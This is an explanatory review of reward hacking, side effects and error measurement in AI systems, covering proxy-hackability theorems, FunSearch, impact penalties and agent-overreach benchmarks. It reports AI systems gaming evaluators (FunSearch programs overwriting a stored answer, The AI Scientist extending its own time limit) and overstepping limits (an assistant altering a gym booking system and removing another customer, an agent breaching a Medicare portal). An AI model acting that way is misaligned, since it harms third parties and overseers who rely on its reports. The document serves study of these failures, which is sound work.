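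The proof is short for policies that can depend on everything that has happened so far. Suppose a proxy is unhackable, and neither it nor the true reward scores all policies equally. The two must then share a best policy and a worst one. A mixture follows the best policy with some probability and the worst one otherwise. Under each reward, any policy X is exactly as good as one of these mixtures. Suppose X matches the 40 per cent mixture under the true reward and the 60 per cent mixture under the proxy. The true reward then ranks the 50 per cent mixture above X, but the proxy ranks it below X, so the proxy is hackable. The two percentages must therefore match for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies identically.

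Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy, or only those that are nearly free of randomness, doesn't avoid the problem, because both restrictions still allow slight variations. Considering only a finite list of policies does help. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any such list there is at least one unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't empty. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this proof needs an extra condition, which excludes some unusual lists, but regards the omission as minor.

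"Imperfect World Models are Exploitable" also extends the main result from faulty rewards to faulty predictions. Even when its reward is correct, an agent that plans with an imperfect model of its surroundings may find an exploit, preferring a policy that works only in the model. This is essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies, and there is no general guarantee against it even when the set is finite.

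These theorems show what could happen but give little indication of how likely it is. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". Under it, a dishwashing reward is hackable if some policy washes dishes badly but solves climate change, although no agent is likely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. A designer can reasonably conclude that a simplified reward is almost never safe to optimise without limit, so safety has to come from something else, such as limiting the search or checking the result.

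### Comparing the result with ordinary behaviour

If nearly every proxy is hackable, the word doesn't help anyone tell a good proxy from a bad one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition that fits ordinary usage better. It has two parts, both of which depend on a reference policy that represents the behaviour the designer had in mind:

- The proxy must correlate with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy.
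- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

The correlation requirement excludes proxies that were never reasonable. If someone trains an agent on the opposite of what they want, the result will be terrible, but nobody would call it reward hacking. The comparison with the reference policy sets a threshold, so a mediocre result doesn't automatically count as a hack.

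One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate a stream of human drivers. The true aim is to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy is average speed. In normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But when the researchers optimised for speed alone, the self-driving cars blocked the slip roads on to the motorway. Traffic already on the motorway then moved freely, which raised the average speed, while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. On a scale where higher is better, the reference policy scored −2,280 for journey times and the new policy scored −57,380. In all five settings they tested, including insulin dosing and language model training, the proxy correlated with the true reward at first, but optimising it produced a worse result than the reference policy.

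The two definitions can give different results for the delivery company. Suppose its reference policy is to choose between A and B at random, which has an average true value of 5.5. The original proxy correlates perfectly with the true value on those two plans. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, choosing D, with a true value of 1, is reward hacking, and choosing C is not. If D's true value were 5.8, choosing it would no longer be hacking under their definition, because the company would be slightly better off than under the reference policy. The proxy would still be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because it would rank D above C, which has a true value of 9.

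Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is closer to what people mean when they complain that a system has gamed its objective. But it depends heavily on the choice of reference policy, because almost nothing counts as a hack if that policy is bad enough.

It also suggests a way to prevent hacking, which is to reward a high proxy score while penalising departures from the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this gives a minimum for the change in true reward:

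true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here r is the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the reference policy's. Both gains are in standard deviations. If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the minimum falls to −0.25, so the true reward may have got worse. The new policy can move further from the reference policy if the proxy is better, and any distance the theorem covers if the proxy is perfect.

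In the traffic simulator, the best policy trained with such a penalty scored −1,150, which is about twice as good as the reference policy and not far short of the −930 achieved by training directly on journey times. The method did less well in a simulated pandemic, where the system set the level of lockdown. The reference policy scored −12.26 and the best penalised policy −10.24, while training on the true reward achieved −2.65. Some of that shortfall may be due to the proxy, which ignored the political damage from some decisions, but a penalty for unusual behaviour will also tend to exclude good ideas that are unusual. The theorem does not cover completely new ideas, since it applies only to policies that stay within situations and actions that sometimes occur under the reference policy. If nobody at the delivery company ever uses lockers, the guarantee covers neither C nor D.

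Reward hacking is also hard to detect because doing so requires knowing the true reward. For the language model, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger scoring model as a stand-in for the true reward. They did not train directly on this stand-in because they found that an agent could hack it too.

### FunSearch

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, produced both new mathematics and blatant cheating. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) describes how the system combines a language model that writes short programs with an evaluator that runs and scores them. The researchers applied it to the cap set problem, which the mathematician Terence Tao once called perhaps his favourite open question.

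The problem concerns a grid in which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of points in the grid with no three on a line, counting lines that wrap round from one edge to the other. The two-dimensional grid has nine points, and its largest cap set has four. The eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points. Mathematicians know the exact size of the largest cap set only up to six dimensions, and there are far too many collections in eight dimensions to check each one.

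In FunSearch, the language model wrote only a function that gives each point a priority. A fixed program then built the cap set by going through the points in order of priority and adding each one unless it would complete a line. A bad priority function therefore leads to a small cap set, not an invalid one. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), which reimplements the method, also scores each function by the size of the set it produces.

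The search followed the four steps almost exactly. In each round, FunSearch picked two earlier programs, favouring those with high scores, and showed them to the language model in order of score. The model wrote a new version. The evaluator ran it, discarded it if it took too long or gave an invalid result, and otherwise stored it with its score. To avoid settling too early on one approach, FunSearch kept several separate populations of programs. It periodically cleared the worst half of these populations and restarted them with copies of successful programs from the rest. The published results took about a million samples from the model.

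FunSearch began with a function that gave every point the same priority, and eventually found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. A program from FunSearch also raised the proven lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow in the long run, from a factor of 2.2180 per added dimension to 2.2184.

The researchers then improved the result themselves. They noticed that the program treated certain groups of coordinates alike, so they restricted the search to constructions with this symmetry. Google DeepMind reports a final limit of 2.2202, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe as the largest improvement in 20 years. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the language models his team used were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the subject. He attributed the creativity to "hill climbing in the code space",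 which means repeatedly keeping small changes that raise the score.

Novikov also described how the programs cheated. Some altered their inputs or global variables, which are values shared with other parts of the code. Some returned complex numbers to scoring code written for ordinary ones, or returned lists of identical vectors that triggered special cases in that code. On one task, the evaluator compared each program's output with a stored correct answer. FunSearch produced code that found this answer in memory and changed it to something easier to match.

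Novikov does not name that task. It was probably not the published cap set search, which scored the size of a set and had no correct answer to compare it with. Even if it was, mathematicians can check the 512-point result without trusting FunSearch. Any two points in the grid determine the third point on their line, so a mathematician can take each of the 130,816 pairs in the set and confirm that the third point is missing from it. An ordinary computer can do this very quickly.

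### Do discoveries and exploits have the same source?

Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process drives both breakthroughs and exploits. FunSearch is strong evidence for this. In FunSearch, a language model proposed code and an evaluator kept whatever scored well. This method kept both a program that built a record cap set and one that altered the stored answer, because both scored well.

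But the argument leaves out that only exploits need a flaw in the scorer or its surroundings. This is why repairing the delivery company's scorer removed plan D and kept plan C. It is fair to say that discoveries and exploits have a common source, as long as this doesn't suggest that people must accept exploits to get discoveries.

The natural reply to the argument is that a common source doesn't matter if people can check the results. A correct proof, for example, is still correct if the same system also wrote many fraudulent ones. Dharna and colleagues largely accept this reply for science, where replication, proof and experiment can separate a real discovery from an artefact. They also mention that AI systems have now solved some important open mathematical problems autonomously.

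The reply is right about cap sets, but it relies on three features of the problem that many tasks lack. The most important is that the researchers wanted only a large set with no three points on a line, and the check covers all of that. No comparable check exists for whether a delivery service is good or an airline policy is fair.

The system must also be unable to change the check. Comparing an output with a correct answer is a sound test only if the program can't edit the answer. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar weakness in The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine learning experiments and writes papers about them. When its experiments exceeded a two-hour limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit in its own code instead of making the experiments faster.

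Finally, the check has to guide the search as well as judge the outcome. The size of a cap set does both, because a set with 500 points is visibly better than one with 490. In the dungeon game NetHack, a check for winning only judges the outcome. To win, a player must retrieve an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. It is easy to tell whether an agent has done this, but agents succeed so rarely that, as with the Lego arm, rewarding only success teaches them nothing. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon killing monsters, and a check for the amulet would have rejected them.

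Checking is still worthwhile when a task lacks some of these features, but it is less conclusive. The delivery company can expose plan D by asking customers when their parcels arrived, but their answers won't reveal whether a plan gets every parcel there on time by having the drivers speed past schools.

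## Side effects that the objective never mentioned

Drivers who speed past schools may deliver their parcels on time, but they endanger people the objective left out. DeepMind researchers encountered a real case of this problem at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne.

### The wrong coils

The Center has a tokamak, a machine that uses magnetic coils to hold plasma, an extremely hot gas, in place for nuclear fusion research. Its physicists had spent years refining their controllers, and the DeepMind team wanted to see whether reinforcement learning could match them. Dharna and colleagues quote a 2023 interview in which Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's lead researchers, recalled that the physicists were in awe when the first successful agent kept the plasma stable for two seconds, "because they thought it wasn't possible".

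The agent had steadied the plasma with coils intended for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Engineers would never have done this because they knew how it would affect the hardware, but the agent had no information about the strain and its objective didn't account for it. The physicists agreed that the agent had found a new control strategy, but asked the team not to use the strategy again in case it eventually broke the machine.

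The agent met its objective and produced the stable plasma that everyone wanted, using a method that impressed experts. It would be a creative success if the strain on the reactor had been acceptable, but it counts as a backfire by side effect. Whether the strain was acceptable depends on how often the method is used. Using it once was arguably worth two seconds of strain, because the machine survived and the experiment showed that a neural network could do the job. As a routine method, the same action could have destroyed the reactor. The physicists' request fits this reading, since they accepted the discovery but didn't want the method repeated.

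The team removed those coils from the agent's available actions and retrained it. The new agent controlled the plasma without the strain. This fix worked because the physicists recognised the problem and knew which coils were causing it, but removing the coils also ruled out any gentler use of them. Dharna and colleagues conclude that designers must specify every operating constraint, even those that seem obvious to experts. This is good advice for constraints that somebody can think of, but even a single machine has more constraints than anyone is likely to write down.

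### Why neglected things get worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows mathematically why a system often changes things its objective doesn't mention.

In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot's objective includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The robot can bring about any state of the world, s, that satisfies a resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0. C increases whenever any attribute increases, so once the resources are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum. The robot keeps raising its score on those J attributes for as long as it can.

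Suppose a workshop has 100 staff hours a week to divide between production and maintenance. The owner values both, with diminishing returns, so the true value of a week is √(production hours) + √(maintenance hours). The robot's objective includes only production.

| Production hours (the proxy) | Maintenance hours | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
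| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The robot helps at first, because the workshop was doing too much maintenance. After 50 hours it starts doing harm, and by 80 the owner is no better off than at the start. The robot continues even when only one hour of maintenance remains, because moving that hour to production raises its score and losing the maintenance doesn't lower it. The owner gains 0.05 from the extra production but loses 1 from the missing maintenance.

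The same reasoning proves Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective must be at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise its score, so it would not have settled.

In the workshop the loss is limited, because nobody can do less than zero hours of maintenance, but other things, such as debt or pollution, can get much worse before they reach a limit. In their main theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. They prove that, however low a level of value we pick, the robot will end up below it if some neglected attribute can fall far enough. This holds for any incomplete set of attributes the designer chooses and any optimisation method the robot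 uses.

One example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but can include only two of these in the objective. Whichever two they choose, optimisation eventually leaves them worse off than when they started, so a better choice would only delay the damage.

The theorem describes a robot that never stops. A workshop robot that stopped between 20 and 80 hours would leave the owner better off. If the workshop had idle hours, the robot could also raise production for a while without taking time from maintenance. The fusion agent fits the model only loosely, since it had no reason to maximise the strain on the machine, but it still caused a problem by ignoring that strain.

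Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a remedy in which people revise the objective as they go, always asking for whatever they currently value most at the margin. The workshop's owner would ask for production until it reached 50 hours, then call a halt. They prove that this gives steady improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how quickly people respond. Without the assumption about waste, the only guaranteed approach is to switch the robot off immediately, because it might sacrifice a great deal of maintenance for a trivial gain in production.

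Another option is to make the robot keep every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. But in the workshop, maintenance would have to stay at 80 hours, so production could never rise above 20. The robot would do no harm, but it also couldn't move 30 hours from maintenance to production, which would have pleased the owner.

### Two penalties for side effects

Keeping everything else constant also requires knowing what "everything else" includes. From about 2018, several researchers tried to avoid this problem by penalising an agent's overall impact, without having to list what people value. Their two best-known proposals are relative reachability and attainable utility preservation.

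Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would otherwise have been:

training reward = task reward − β × average over all states x of max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x))

Here s is the current state and b is a baseline state. R(b, x) measures how easily the agent could get from b to x, on a scale from 0 for impossible to 1 for immediate. β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a room has four states, depending on whether the robot is on the left or the right and whether a vase is intact or broken. If we ignore distance, a robot that has left the vase intact can reach all four states. One that has broken it can reach only the two with a broken vase, so the loss of reachability, averaged over the four states, is 0.5. With a β of 10, the penalty for breaking the vase is 5 points.

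The agent's behaviour depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If b is the agent's starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including changes made by other people. In one of the team's simulations, such an agent would stop a person from eating a dish of sushi. If b is the state that would exist had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt could collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent. The team therefore preferred to compare each action with doing nothing for just that step, and to look ahead for delayed effects.

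Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published in 2020, also compares each action with doing nothing for one step. It measures how the action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals:

training reward = task reward − λ × [sum over i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|] ÷ [sum over i of Qᵢ(nothing)]

Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect if it took the action and then pursued auxiliary goal i as well as possible. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary goals needn't be things that anyone wants, and randomly chosen ones worked in the team's experiments. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, putting the vase on a shelf and opening a cupboard, and each has a Q of 10 if the agent does nothing. Breaking the vase reduces the first Q to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, so the penalty before multiplying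 by λ is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5.

Suppose the agent picks up a key that raises the value of the cupboard goal from 10 to 20. The penalty is again 0.5, because the formula treats gains in ability like losses. This is deliberate, since a powerful agent can do a lot of damage. But the penalty also discourages an agent from inventing a tool or finding a better route that would help with many other goals.

Relative reachability doesn't penalise new abilities, but it does penalise irreversible changes, whether or not people want them. It would penalise the cook for thickening the soup with mashed potato, because the potato can't be recovered. A designer can lower β, the weight on the penalty, until making the soup is worthwhile, but breaking some things may then become worthwhile too.

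The tokamak would be difficult for both methods. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for a plasma controller because the plasma soon becomes unstable, so nearly every useful action has a large effect compared with doing nothing. Both methods also depend on a model of what an action changes. If the model doesn't include wear on the metal, neither penalty will discourage actions that strain the machine.

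Laidlaw and colleagues penalise departures from a reference policy. This avoids the first difficulty because it compares the agent's behaviour with normal behaviour rather than inaction. Using the physicists' existing controllers as the reference would have discouraged the unusual use of the coils, even if nobody had modelled the wear, but it would also have made the new control strategy harder to discover.

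### What followed

Researchers first tested both penalties in small grid worlds. In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a much larger game with patterns that grow and change by themselves. They reduced side effects using a single randomly generated auxiliary goal. In the same year, Krakovna's group published a method that rewards agents for keeping possible future tasks achievable. These were advances, but a game has fixed rules and a programmer who can count the damage, while an agent with access to someone's files and the internet works without either.

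In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) later converted a set of the grid worlds into text to test language models. One is based on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and its shortest route to the exit pushes a box into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. The visible reward does not depend on the box, but a hidden score deducts points for leaving it in a bad position. The researchers told the models which actions were available but gave them no objective and did not mention the box.

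All four models scored lower on the hidden measure than on the visible one, by between 6.4 and 9.5 points on average. The original Sokoban test deducts at most 10 points for the box, so the models lost most of the points they could have lost. Even GPT-5-mini, which had the smallest gap, must have left the box in a bad position in at least 64 per cent of its games. Çağatan and Zhao do not regard the gap as large, and it is small compared with the maximum score of about 45. It is unclear whether the models should be blamed, since a model that has not been told the box matters has little reason to take the longer route.

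### Measuring collateral damage by agents

Recent tests of language-model agents mostly check whether an action was authorised rather than how much it changed the world. This handles some cases better than side-effect penalties do. For example, permanently deleting a file is fine if the user asked for it, but changing a file the user wanted left alone is a fault even if the change is easy to undo.

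*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls an agent overeager if it completes a harmless request but also takes steps the user never authorized. In one example, four coding agents received the same request to tidy up. Each kept a different set of files, and three deleted an old settings file. Deleting files is a sensible part of tidying up, but the agents had to infer which files the user still wanted, so the damage had little to do with lack of skill.

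It is hard to test whether an agent will respect limits that nobody has stated. If the prompt lists what the agent may touch, a program can check whether it complied. But as *Overeager Coding Agents* points out, the agent can then match its actions against the text, so the test no longer measures whether it can work out the limits for itself. Agents need that ability in practice because real users rarely list everything that is off-limits.

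The same instruction can also be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. A request to cancel Maria's booking, for example, is risky if two Marias have bookings. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) builds this into a benchmark of 201 tasks from 47 templates, in which agents can alter shared records. A fixed program checks separately whether the agent reached the goal and whether it made changes the user had not authorised. A check on the goal alone would not detect that an agent had also cancelled the other Maria's booking.

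Two other tests give overall rates, and both are high:

- *SNARE* (2026) reports overeager behaviour in 19.51 per cent of benign tasks. Its scenarios combine 24 patterns of overreach with different tasks, files and forms of user consent, and the researchers kept 1,000 that passed a series of checks.
- *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) reports that leading coding agents completed more than 95 per cent of its tasks on average, but completed only 37.0 per cent safely. In roughly 58 of every 100 attempts, then, the agent did the job and also caused harm.

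*SNARE* searches for scenarios that bring out overreach, and *VeriHarm-Bench* uses a curated set of tasks, so neither figure estimates how often agents cause damage in ordinary work. The results are better evidence that a success rate can leave out damage. A company that looked only at completed tasks in the second test would conclude that the agent was almost perfect.

Unauthorised actions shouldn't all count equally, because correcting a typo in a neighbouring file is far less serious than deleting a database. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore gives two scores. One measures how far the agent exceeded what a reasonable user would think they had authorised. The other measures the consequences of those extra actions, including whether anyone can reverse them and whether they reach beyond the agent's workspace.

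The instructions base the first score on whether a reasonable user would be "surprised or annoyed" by the full set of changes. These reactions should be treated separately, because a user may be surprised and delighted when an agent notices and repairs a second, more serious bug. The test also doesn't penalise agents for refusing too much or asking too many questions, so an agent that did nothing would get an excellent score. Training agents on this measure alone could produce something like the workshop robot that never moves.

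In most tests, the damage stays inside a simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute ran less contained tests of hacking ability, with open internet access and some of the developers' safeguards turned off. According to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*, the institute examined 122 runs and found 19 cases, spread over 10 runs, in which an agent took action involving real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The conditions were deliberately permissive, so the rate is a poor guide to normal use. But the cases show that test designers can also forget to mention the outside world when they set an objective.

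### The gym class

A much more ordinary incident came to light in August 2026. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, summarised an ABC News report about an AI assistant booking gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval so it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

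ASD relates the incident to specification gaming, but if the user only wanted to get into the class, "side effect" is a better description. The assistant achieved what the user wanted but harmed someone else, who had given it no instructions and could not object. The user might even have been pleased, in which case judging the action only by the user's intention would miss the harm.

Relative reachability would penalise the irreversible removal of another customer's name from the gym's waiting list, but only if its model included the list. The same penalty would apply if the assistant had removed its own user's name at the user's request. A simple rule against changing other customers' bookings would work better, but only if someone had anticipated the need for it.

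### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) describes the task as research into public spending on medicines.

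The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare statistics service, run by the agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" during internal training and evaluation.

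This incident is best classified as a backfire by side effect. The agent was looking for information relevant to its task and found another source when one failed, so this was hardly a blunder. It also didn't fake a result, unlike the delivery company's plan D. The harm was an intrusion into a government system, which a request to research medical spending doesn't mention. This classification assumes that OpenAI wanted the research itself. If OpenAI instead wanted to test how well the agent could work from public sources, an answer based on non-public data would defeat the purpose, and the incident would also be specification gaming.

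The direct damage seems to have been limited. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or established ongoing access. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds the incident significant less for its immediate effects on cyber security than for what it revealed about the country's preparedness. The break-in was still unacceptable, and Services Australia's staff had to confirm the weakness, investigate and strengthen the system.

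They could not begin until somebody told them about the breach, which took place on 19 June, Australian time. According to Information Age, OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the agency's security team noticed the email the following afternoon. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee applies to a robot whose objective people keep revising, and it depends on those people seeing what the robot has done before it changes much. This agent got into the portal within about an hour, early on a Friday morning.

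## Errors, and how they differ from pursuit of a wrong goal

The Medicare agent was plainly competent, but in many failures it is harder to tell whether the system was competent. Suppose a delivery driver leaves a parcel at number 14 instead of number 41. The driver may have misread the label, or may have correctly followed a wrong address supplied by the depot. A neighbour watching the delivery would see the same thing either way.

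Repeating the delivery would help distinguish the two cases. A careless driver will probably get it right next time, or leave the parcel somewhere else, while a driver with the wrong address will go back to number 14. Language models are easier to test this way than drivers. Their output is partly random, so answers can differ between attempts, and a tester can ask the same question thirty times without earlier attempts affecting later ones.

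### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measurement in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether very capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing goals nobody intended or by acting in ways that serve no goal. One of the team, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), had questioned the common assumption that a superintelligent system would consistently pursue a single goal. He pointed out that humans, apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet, are "a hot mess" of inconsistent and self-defeating behaviour.

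The measurement uses a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Error is the average squared distance between a system's answers and the correct answer. Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between the system's answers and their average. Statisticians usually calculate these across many versions of a model, each trained on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead asked one finished model the same question repeatedly. They defined error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. A score of 0 means the system always fails in the same way, and a score of 1 means all of its error comes from inconsistency.

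Suppose a question has three options, A, B and C, and A is correct. We can write each answer as three numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, so the correct answer is (1, 0, 0).

- A system that always picks B has an average answer of (0, 1, 0). This differs from the correct answer by 1 in the first place and 1 in the second, so bias² is 1² + 1² = 2. No answer differs from the average, so the variance is 0 and the error-incoherence is 0 ÷ 2 = 0.
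- A system that picks all three options equally often has an average answer of (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Its bias² is (⅔)² + (⅓)² + (⅓)², or about 0.67. Each individual answer is just as far from the average, so the variance is also about 0.67. The error-incoherence is 0.67 ÷ 1.33 = 0.5.

The second system scores 0.5 rather than 1 because its average is also some way from the correct answer. Half its error therefore counts as bias, even though it picks no wrong option more often than the others.

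### What the study found

Hägele and colleagues tested some of the leading reasoning models of summer 2025, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models in several sizes. The tasks included two multiple-choice tests, GPQA for difficult science and MMLU for general knowledge. They also included SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and automatic tests check the repair. The researchers also asked the models questions about safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives.

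The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice tests, they put ten different sets of worked examples before the question and took three answers with each set. Their main results use a logarithmic version of the formula instead of squared error, but they report similar patterns with both.

The most consistent finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions an agent takes. Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

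This doesn't show that reasoning for longer makes a model erratic. A model that assigns similar probability to two answers may write more and also be less predictable in which one it gives. When the researchers set the models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which would be surprising if length were the cause.

Model size had a less regular effect. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model had reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate on every group. Their errors also became more consistent on the easy questions, but on the hardest group error-incoherence stayed level or rose, a trend the researchers call noisy. Google's Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

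Asked a safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two available answers on almost every attempt. The researchers chose this example because it was one of the most variable in the set, so it isn't typical. But it shows that a single run can be misleading. Two people who each asked once, a minute apart, could have reported opposite conclusions about whether the model cared about its survival.

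Knowing which kind of error dominates also helps in choosing a remedy. The researchers collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but bias did not change. Averaging therefore reduces random mistakes but does not correct an error that all the answers share. It is also of limited use for agents that act in the world, because an agent cannot average repeated attempts at an action such as deleting a file.

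### Bias is not the same as a wrong goal

A consistent miscalculation also produces errors dominated by bias, so Hägele and colleagues are too quick to interpret such errors as systematic misalignment, meaning consistent pursuit of the wrong objective. Someone who believes that every fourth year is a leap year will always say that 1900 had 366 days. Their error-incoherence is 0, but they are trying to give the right answer and would correct themselves if someone explained the rule about centuries.

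In the "Hot Mess" study, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between about 47,000 and 5 million adjustable numbers, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical bowl. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, and the researchers concluded that networks learn the correct objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. The critical essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that the small networks missed the lowest point because they could not follow the path, and that there is no reason to think they were aiming anywhere else. This seems right, and if so, the fall in bias mostly reflects growing skill and is weak evidence about what a much more capable system would aim for.

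The inference can also fail in the other direction, because an unchanging goal can produce answers with high variance. A pupil who avoids work by copying homework from whoever is sitting nearest will hand in different wrong answers every week. An agent that takes whatever shortcut is available could look just as erratic. By contrast, the errors of the agent that followed an "anti-expert" around the coloured spheres, an example of goal misgeneralisation, would correctly show up as bias.

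The method also needs a known correct answer, and the result depends on where that answer comes from. The Lego arm's upside-down brick was pure bias when measured against a finished stack, but it was not an error when measured against the arm's reward. Similarly, the SWE-bench measurement counts failed tests, so an agent that cheated its way past every test would have no error to divide into bias and variance.

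Hägele and colleagues recognise this problem and split bias into two parts: how far the system departs from its training objective, and how far that objective departs from what people intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate wherever the objective is poor, because the other sources of error shrink as systems improve. Their results are therefore not evidence that specification gaming is rare, and they conclude that it deserves relatively more research. They could measure only how much the answers to open-ended safety questions varied, because those questions had no agreed answer.

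### Disputes over the measurement

"Anthropic's 'Hot Mess' paper overstates its case" also criticises the use of the word "incoherent". A model that almost never errs would score as highly incoherent if its few errors were random, while a broken model that gives the same output to everything would score as perfectly coherent. The essay also describes the results on model size as mixed at best. For example, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest.

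One of the researchers agreed with some of this. They replied that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. *The Hot Mess of AI* now uses "error-incoherence", though its conference listing still has "incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence "inconsistent" and describe the effect of long tasks as their most robust finding.

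In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) ran made-up answers through the study's own code and found a deeper problem. The table shows three of their cases for a question whose correct answer is A, with the squared errors worked out.

| Answers in nine attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence (squared error) | Error-incoherence (study's main measure) |
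|---|---|---|---|---|
| A eight times, B once | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| B eight times, A once | 1.58 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| A, B and C three times each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The first two systems are equally steady, since each departs from its usual answer once in nine attempts. The first scores as almost entirely incoherent and the second as almost entirely coherent, only because the first system's usual answer is right. On the study's main measure, a system that is nearly always correct scores as more incoherent than one that guesses.

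Graham and colleagues show that, across a whole test, the main measure is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a small model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right eight times, and on the second it gives one wrong answer eight times and another wrong answer twice. Four answers differ from its usual ones and twelve are wrong, so it scores 0.33. A larger model gets each question right nine times out of ten. Two answers differ from its usual ones and two are wrong, so it scores 1. The larger model departs from its usual answers half as often and makes a sixth as many mistakes, but its score is three times as high. The effect remains with squared error, which gives 0.27 and 0.90.

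Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the study's raw data using four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same was true on GPQA.

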